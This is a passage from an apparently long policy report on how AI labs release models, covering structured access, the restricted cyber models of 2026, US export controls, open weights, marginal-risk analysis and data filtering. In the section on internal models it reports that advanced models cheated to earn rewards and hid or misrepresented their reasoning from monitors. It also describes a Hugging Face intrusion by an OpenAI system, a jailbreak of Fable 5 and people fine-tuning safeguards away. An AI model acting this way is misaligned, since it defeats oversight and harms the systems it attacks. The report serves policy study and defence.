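| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model on the developer's own site or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
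| API | Connect their own programs to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Also study the data and code behind it | BLOOM, from an international research project |

The range of access levels is useful because each level has different risks and lets outsiders check different things. A fully closed model is hard to misuse, but it is hard to audit and concentrates power in the company that owns it. Staged release is hard to place among the levels, however, because a lab can use stages with any of the others.

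Solaiman and another group of colleagues revised this picture in *Beyond Release* (2025). A release decision determines which parts of a system are available, but whether people can use them depends on resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. For instance, a clinic may be free to download a model but have no computer that can run it, while someone with a phone can use a model whose weights are secret. They compared two open-weight models with two closed ones and found that similar considerations applied to all four. They also considered scale, because the number of users affects how well anyone can manage the risks.

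Kembery and colleagues had made a related argument two months earlier. They described an access decision as a choice about which part of a model to make available, how it can be used and who can use it. Potential users include the company's own staff, governments, outside auditors, business partners, researchers and the public. Previous research had concentrated on the public and neglected the other groups. They wanted companies to publish criteria for widening access, withdrawing it and not releasing a model at all. They also asked governments to consider how to help people who lose access they have come to rely on, a problem that became much more concrete in June 2026.

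### The restricted models of 2026

By 2026, some models had become very good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that developers make low-risk abilities widely available and control access to riskier ones, so that defenders benefit most.

Anthropic took this approach in April with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic described the model as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws, and published 244 pages about it without announcing plans to sell it. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this programme, Project Glasswing, later added about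 150 more.

The Brennan Center (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, as the publicly accessible version of the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and biological threats. Offering closely related models with different permissions for different users is a direct form of structured access.

OpenAI argued for giving more people access, with safeguards that vary by user. Lawfare describes a programme that gave qualifying defenders tiered access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had planned an open launch for the more general GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

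Google launched its own scheme, DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, on September 2 (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). It gives early access to "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. On September 30, Google revealed its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, but AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding it from the public for the time being. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that trusted cybersecurity defenders would get it first and paying subscribers next, after more testing. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would widen access once it considered the model robust enough.

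Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13, after giving defenders a 13-day head start (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). In the earlier example of a model that finds 2,000 flaws, maintainers who can repair 50 a week would have fixed about 90 in that time. A short head start is less of a problem if the public version refuses to help with hacking, as Fable 5 was meant to. Google may also have found problems in testing and fixed them before October. But two weeks with trusted defenders would reveal little about how criminals might use the model.

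Google may also have limited Argon's release for commercial reasons. Mills notes that Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that some employees found the model's performance lacking in internal tests. Google called this inaccurate. A company with an unfinished product has commercial reasons to limit its initial release. Serving paying subscribers next also makes business sense, but paying for a subscription does little to show that someone is trustworthy.

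In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 to everyone in stages, starting with a weak model and moving to stronger ones, so the public had time to get used to machine-written text. In 2026, Google instead gave its strongest model to a few organisations first and then to everyone else. This helps the organisations with early access, but the rest of the public gets the full capability all at once.

### The government's part

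An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can attack computers (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developers and the government would choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

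Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those at Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, though the government's letter gave no details. The trick essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model had found a few minor flaws that people already knew about, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours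 on Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a trick that worked broadly. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and was keeping customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, the shutdown prevented very little harm. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check that description. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after the model's release. It added that the jailbreak report had apparently come from Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner.

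The government first let a set of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on June 30. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. The shutdown showed the main advantage of structured access, since Anthropic could withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people at once, which it could not have done if they had downloaded the weights. But those people had built their work on a model that Anthropic could withdraw on a Friday evening.

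OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the export controls. OpenAI said it had told the government who its first partners were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the government had vetted them. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news". According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

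The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. The government now influences who gets a model early and when the public can have it, and other companies saw from the export controls what might happen if they refused a request. Adam Conner, who wrote the analysis, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to set the rules and to include public disclosure and a right to go to court.

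The evidence of government pressure is strong for OpenAI, which changed its plans at the government's request and waited for approval. Google also took part in the voluntary process with Argon, but it is unclear whether the government influenced the timing. A licensing system would at least have published rules that a lab could read before designing its safeguards. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group Protect Democracy sued for information about it in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) observed that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments.

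Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. The three companies' experience in 2026 supports this. Without such a process, a lab cannot prepare because it does not know what it has to prove, and the public cannot tell whether officials are reducing danger or settling a quarrel.

### Choosing the first users

A developer that controls access to a model also chooses who can scrutinize it. OpenAI picked its four partners in 2019 and negotiated the terms with them. A company could exclude a university that has embarrassed it, or a security firm that competes with one of its investors. The Axios newsletter describes selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders can use the best tools.

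Involving the government changes who holds this power but doesn't remove it. Conner imagines an administration secretly approving its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the other party's. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but Conner argues that nobody would find out if the rules were secret.

It would be better to give the decision to people who do not profit from it. When researchers used AI to disguise dangerous proteins, a non-profit vetted access to their sensitive data. An AI lab could pay for a similar body, which would publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. The body would have to decide quickly, because Argon's restricted period lasted less than two weeks.

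Some of the organisations that most need early access could do little with it. IAPS warns that hospitals and utilities may fall behind because they lack money and expertise. The executive order calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including the restricted models where appropriate. In *Beyond Release*'s terms, these organisations also need staff who can run the model and install the fixes it suggests.

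### Doing research on someone else's service

Outside researchers can do less with a model offered as a service than with a copy of it. They usually can't examine the model's internals, and the lab may change or retire a version during an experiment. Kembery and colleagues warn that tight limits could delay safety research while models are still relatively safe to study, which is when that research is most useful. Limits on fine-tuning could also hinder people who want to improve a model in a language with few written texts.

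A lab can meet part of this objection by offering researchers more than ordinary customers get. It could keep old versions of a model running for two years, and let researchers fine-tune the model through the API and publish what they find. Kembery and colleagues favour such interfaces because a lab can withdraw them if something goes wrong.

Researchers also have to trust that the service is giving them the real model. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy that had "discreetly hamstrung" researchers who used Fable 5 to create competing AI models, according to *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026). As described, the policy was aimed at competition, not at outside research in general. The secrecy matters more than the restriction, because a researcher who is openly refused can look for another model, while one who is quietly given worse answers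 may conclude that the model is weaker than it is or that her own idea has failed. Any lab that wants outsiders to check its models should tell them whenever it limits what they receive.

### Models that stay inside the lab

A model can be harmful even when it is kept from the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

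The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at cheating to get the reward. Developers also used to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it. The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed the concern. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

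In September, Mills reported that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra because of security issues. So labs do sometimes decide not to release a model, even when that is expensive.

One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and sell only narrower products based on them, for example in science or business. This would keep the strongest models away from criminals and make them easier to switch off. But a few companies would have abilities that nobody else has, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice when something goes wrong. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. An unreleased model can do damage outside a lab if its developers give it tools and internet access.

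The US framework works poorly for models that a lab doesn't plan to release. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, but the 30 days of government access are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners. Without such a plan, the period never starts. Kembery and colleagues' approach would be more useful because it treats a company's own staff as one of the groups whose access needs rules. Before discussing a launch date, a lab could decide which employees may run an unreleased model, what tools they may connect to it and who can stop them.

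## Releasing model weights

A lab that offers its model as a service can undo an update that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. When the paper was written, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI had no way to recall those copies.

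### What changes when anyone can download a model

A developer can ask a website to take a model down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using and sharing it. It is also hard to get people to install a safer version. Seger and colleagues point out that a software update usually helps the person who installs it, while a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability. Anyone who wanted that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

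The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. This helps hospitals, which can run the model on their own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. But scammers get the same privacy, and they have no account that the developer could close.

Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards optional. Filters that check requests and answers are separate from the model, so users don't have to run them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this slow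 and expensive.

The same freedom helps researchers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, outside safety researchers could examine a model close to the best in the world without asking permission. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that weights alone are not enough for some research. For example, finding out where a model's prejudices come from also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish.

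### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a compromise in early 2023 with its first LLaMA large language model. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone leaked the weights, and anyone could download them.

Seger and colleagues expect such leaks to be frequent, because a model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each approved researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, through malice or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with 20 researchers and 63% with 1,000, by the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse.

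Careful vetting would lower these figures. Seger and colleagues also suggest putting a unique fingerprint in each copy, which might deter a recipient from leaking it and would help the lab find out who had. But the lab can't retrieve leaked weights, and a leak may well happen if it sends them to hundreds of people, so it should first ask whether it would accept a public release. A breach is easier to fix under structured access, because the lab can cancel a stolen password.

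In July 2023 Meta let the public download the weights of Llama 2. The licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred everyone from using its output to train other language models. These terms protected Meta from its largest competitors but would do little to deter criminals, who are already willing to break the law.

### The case for keeping some models closed

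Seger and colleagues wrote later that year, when Meta was the best-known champion of open models. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers will soon build some models that could contribute to extreme harm, meaning significant physical harm or disruption of key functions of society.
2. Publishing the weights of such models would help attackers more than defenders.
3. Other arrangements can provide many of the benefits of openness at less risk.

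The reviews conclude that developers should not release the weights of some highly capable models, at least initially. A model could become safe to release later, once society has better defences.

The premise about extreme harm was a forecast. Seger and colleagues did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous, though they cited Anthropic's warning that serious biological misuse might be only two or three years away. The leading labs now treat the danger as real. In July 2025 OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. The premise now looks sound for the most capable systems, but both of these models were closed, so it still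 needs testing for each model that a developer wants to open.

Seger and colleagues rely on Shevlane and Dafoe's work for the claim about attackers and add a point about cost. They estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing power to train the largest Llama 2 model. Once the weights were public, anyone could run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs to find one serious flaw in a power company's software might not need many hours. Publishing one model can also expose others, since researchers have used open-weight models to find attacks that worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seger and colleagues still call their conclusion tentative, because the balance depends on the model and on what people use it for.

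The table shows how they assess the benefits of openness and what they would offer instead.

| Benefit | What open weights add | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | A lot for complex safety problems, less for simple bugs | Independent auditors, special access for researchers, rewards for reporting safety problems |
| Faster progress | Most for new uses of a model, less for building more powerful ones, which few can afford | Add-ons that the developer reviews, approved research partners, large prizes for safety breakthroughs |
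| Wider control over AI | A say for programmers who build on the model, little for the general public | Citizens' assemblies, oversight boards chosen by the public, regulation |

The premise about alternatives is the weakest. Most of the substitutes in the table depend on a lab or a government agreeing to provide them, and whoever provides them can usually take them away. Seger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that an independent body decide which researchers get access, because they worry that labs will choose friendly auditors. But someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need such a body, and the lab can't take the model back. This permanence makes open weights dangerous, but also valuable to people who don't trust the lab.

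Seger and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that open weights spread power less widely than their supporters claim. Meta could build other people's improvements to Llama into its own products and hire programmers who already knew its tools. Few outsiders could afford to train a rival model from scratch.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" makes five recommendations, three of which concern the decision to release a model. First, developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to release openly at first. Second, before releasing a model openly, its developer should assess both how it behaves as released and what users could turn it into by modifying it. Third, developers should consider safer alternatives, such as a staged release through a service, which also tests whether an open release would be safe. If the lab has to keep adding safeguards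 between stages, people would probably misuse an open version, because they could remove those safeguards.

Seger and colleagues recommend that developers, standards bodies and open-source communities work out together which parts of a model are safe to publish, and in which combinations. They also recommend that governments use liability law, licences or fines to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. They note that liability can't stop a release in advance, and that a victim may struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm.

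### Measuring marginal risk

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued that this debate lacked a proper comparison, and that researchers should estimate an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same information is already on Wikipedia. The 25 authors included many academics, as well as people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which release or host open models.

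Their framework has six steps. The table summarises how they applied it to attackers who use AI to find flaws in software.

| Step | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or governments use a model to search software for flaws |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one good flaw |
| Assess the existing defences | Organisations use several layers of protection, search for flaws themselves and reward people who report them |
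| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding at this with an open model; closed models are easier to monitor, but their developers can't easily tell a criminal's search from a defender's |
| Ask how easily society could defend itself | Defenders can use the same models, and have better access to their own systems |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models will not greatly change the balance |

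Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in one case they studied, but a lot of risk for fake sexual images of real people. Open models had made these images much easier to produce, and some could run on a phone, so it was too late to contain the models. They recommended acting against people who share the images or distribute models specially altered to make them.

They also graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, including Seger and colleagues' work, which they graded on cyberattacks. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't by itself show that open models have increased the danger.

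The lack of evidence doesn't show that a release is safe, either. The most convincing evidence of marginal risk is a record of real misuse, which a developer can't have before the release, when it would be most useful. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, or cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. A developer could therefore complete all six steps carefully and still not know whether to publish.

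The answers also go out of date. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Researchers ran this experiment, so it doesn't establish how much misuse is happening. But it casts doubt on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, because attackers can exploit a flaw that defenders have already fixed if users are slow to get the update.

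The framework has changed how people argue about open models more than how they test them. Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

### American policy since 2024

The US government adopted the idea of marginal risk in its main study of the question. President Biden had requested a report on open-weight models in his 2023 executive order on AI, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published it in July 2024. NTIA (2024) considered restricting the release of weights, promoting it, or monitoring the risks and preparing to respond. It chose the last option and recommended no restrictions on the models then available.

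The NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions on open model weights were justified or that they never would be. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called measuring the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and acknowledged that its report offered little insight into future models.

This position was reasonable in 2024, when waiting seemed to carry little risk. But monitoring works only if the government can act on what it learns. Officials can ask a developer to delay a release if they discover a danger beforehand. After the release, they can warn people and help them prepare, but they can't withdraw the model.

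The Trump administration has leaned further towards openness. It revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, while leaving the decision to each developer. The government has continued to monitor these models. In 2026 its AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was well behind the best closed American models.

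The voluntary testing framework that the White House set up in 2026 does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, the government has no process for testing the models that nobody can switch off after release. The strongest models are closed, which is a reason to start with them. But American open-weight developers could also give the government early access, which would be more useful for their models because a mistaken release would be permanent.

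### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before 2025, developers of open-weight models usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of what happens after someone alters the model. OpenAI tried to measure that before it released gpt-oss, by training private copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one as good.

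OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability by altering it, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The researchers compared their altered copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the High level, and with the best open-weight models of the time.

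| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal overall on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests | No comparison |

The altered copies almost never refused a request, so the original safeguards gave little protection against an attacker like this. The model's limited ability reduced the danger. In the hacking tests that most resembled a real network, it solved nothing without hints from the researchers. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, and the company released it.

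This was a much better test than counting refusals because it measured what a skilled attacker could do, and OpenAI published enough for others to criticise it. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, though SecureBio took part and other outsiders gave feedback.

Some of the study's weaknesses made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was compared with other open-weight models. For example, the researchers did not give the other models the same dangerous training, so those models were probably more capable than they appeared. Other weaknesses made gpt-oss look less dangerous. The training sets were small, and the researchers gave the model only simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of it.

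The test also measured only the worst that OpenAI could make gpt-oss do in the summer of 2025. Someone who downloaded the model that summer can apply techniques invented since. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set conditions that trigger a new evaluation after a release. A later test can't undo the release, but defenders can use it to learn what to expect, and the developer can use it to decide about its next model.

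### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove a model's safeguards, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

Researchers trained one model on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach dangerous biology. The strictest filter used a list of suspicious terms and discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

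The researchers then asked the models questions about harmless biology related to dangerous research. The filtered models did much worse on these than the ordinary one, and about as well on unrelated subjects. To see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the researchers trained the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the material, whereas earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

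This is the most promising result so far for open-weight safety, but the attack was fairly cheap. It took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend 10,000 times as much. A larger model would cost more to retrain, so the comparison isn't exact, but the experiment can't show how well filtering would withstand an attack by a wealthy group.

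Filtering also has limits that more money won't remove. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Another kind of protection helped with this, but no defence the team tried withstood a combination of attacks. The models tested were also far weaker than the leading ones, and a quiz measures knowledge better than it measures the ability to carry out a long project.

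OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without that cut. A model can still learn a lot from half a dataset, which may partly explain the difference. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, and complain that developers rarely publish them.

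They also think filtering works better for whole areas of science than for general habits, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. It remains unclear whether filtering could separate attack from defence in computer security. Both need much the same knowledge, so a model that knew nothing about how hackers break in would be bad at defending against them.

This is one of 16 unsolved technical problems they list. Others include training models to resist tampering, testing them against realistic tampering, trying out partial access before a full release, and tracing what happens to a model after release. Tracing is hard because one company may build a model, a second may alter it and a third may put it in a product, each in a different country. If the product causes harm, investigators may not be able to tell who introduced the fault.

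### Open-weight models in late 2026

These problems matter more as open-weight models improve. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them were about three months behind the best closed models on average. For the period from January 2026, it put the gap at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, found a larger gap on tests with secret questions. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the public scores.

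Models' hacking abilities have had more attention because attackers could use them immediately. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail at hacking.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
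| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The estimates all put the gap at well under a year, but they use different tests, so the difference between AISI's figure and Epoch AI's in October doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that a narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, was a particularly large advance. If open-weight models matched it four to seven months later, the restriction would have given defenders until some time between August and November to prepare.

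Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. American companies also publish weights. OpenAI has gpt-oss, and Google released Gemma 4 in April, with some restrictions on its use. In July the start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters.

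Meta has moved away from releasing its model weights. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 the company introduced Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. The investor Tunguz (2026) counts it among open-source releases, but Epoch AI's table is probably the better guide because it records how each model is available.

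Meta may have had both safety and commercial reasons for this change. A company has reason to release weights if it wants others to build on its technology and wants to weaken its rivals' products, but it has less reason once it has a leading model to sell.

### When a rival publishes anyway

Supporters of open release often argue that one lab achieves little by keeping its weights private if a rival publishes a similar model. This was part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well, so an attacker would have gained little from gpt-oss.

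The objection is much weaker for a lab that is ahead. Suppose a closed model is six months ahead of every open one. If its developer publishes the weights, attackers get its abilities six months early. If the developer waits, defenders have six months to use the model and repair what they can, although, as with a withheld paper, the delay helps only if somebody uses that time.

Releasing weights can do little to advance open-weight models when the lab is in the middle of the field, as Meta's decision about Muse Spark shows. Muse Spark scored about 155 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Twelve days later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored about 152, and it followed with Kimi K3 in July. Epoch AI treats 8 points as roughly four months of progress, so publishing Muse Spark's weights might have moved open-weight models forward by a little under two months. Even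 that gain is uncertain because the two scores' margins of error overlap.

Another argument for releasing weights is that defenders can use them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI system broke into its network. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same tools could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, so its experience is weak evidence of what a hospital could do with the same model.

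### Small steps towards a dangerous total

Comparing each new model only with the last one also lets risk build up in small steps. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 150, and experts think any model above 165 would be too dangerous to publish. If developers agree to release weights only when a model scores no more than 2 points above the best one already available, and each new model uses the full allowance, the eighth will score 166. All eight developers will have followed the rule, and each can truthfully report that its release added very little.

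In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues likewise advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring risk to a high or critical level even if no single release raised it much. In the example, a developer could compare its model with what was available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, and refuse to publish anything above 165, whatever its rivals had done.

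A fixed capability limit gives an advantage to developers who exceed it. If one developer stops releasing weights at a score of 165 and another publishes a model that scores 167, the first loses customers and influence, and attackers get the dangerous model anyway. The limit would have to bind most of the developers who could reach it, including those in China, and someone would have to test their models before release. Neither NTIA's advice to monitor nor a voluntary American framework for closed models meets these requirements.

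The right limit would also change as defenses improve. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is less dangerous once hospitals install fixes within a day. Governments can work on these defenses whether or not developers agree to a limit. Because open-weight models trail closed ones by months, governments can treat each advance in a closed model as a warning of what anyone may soon be able to download, and start repairing the systems that model can break.

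## Sharing safety findings with staff, other labs, evaluators and the public

A lab that keeps its methods and weights private still has to decide whom to tell about the dangers it finds. If a closed model becomes able to break into hospital systems, for example, hospitals can prepare only if someone at the lab warns them. The lab's own staff, other labs, outside evaluators and the public each need different information.

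### Need-to-know rules inside a lab

Few AI companies have published rules about what their employees may tell each other. Conjecture, a small London company that works on AI safety, published the most detailed one, its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). Safety research can reveal ways to make AI more capable, and Conjecture wanted to stop those from spreading. Wasil and colleagues knew of no other major lab that had disclosed a similar policy.

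The policy sorts projects into three levels, much as security teams label messages under the Traffic Light Protocol.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to share more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, who may include outsiders | Everyone on the project and the company's coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company | Everyone on the project must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
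| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and the company assumes it can never take the information back |

Suppose an engineer at Conjecture discovers a trick that trains models faster. She and the coordinator agree to make the project secret, list everyone who knows about it and move the files to a folder that only those people can open. If she wants a colleague's help, she asks the project leader and then tells everyone on the list, and the coordinator settles any objections. She may tell the rest of the company that she has a secret project, but nothing more. If someone asks her directly, she should admit that the company hides some of its work and explain why. The company dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior leaders, but is lenient about honest mistakes.

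Conjecture limited the policy to findings that speed up AI capabilities and excluded anything that was merely embarrassing. A manager would therefore find it hard to use the policy to hide a test on which a rival did better, which former DeepMind researchers said their company had done. The policy even covers Conjecture's interest in a technique somebody else has already published. Other developers might take this interest as a sign that the technique is worth trying.

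The policy strongly favours secrecy. Anyone can ask to make a project secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Making it less secret requires the whole team to agree, so one member can hold up a warning that other labs need. Staff are also supposed to share secrets in conversation rather than in writing where possible. Keeping fewer written records reduces what can be stolen, but it also leaves a review board with less to check.

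The coordinator knows every secret. At Conjecture, the coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who as a student had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2. One person can do this job in a small company, but in a lab with thousands of employees, the coordinator would delay everyone's work and be the most valuable target for a spy.

### The chance of a leak

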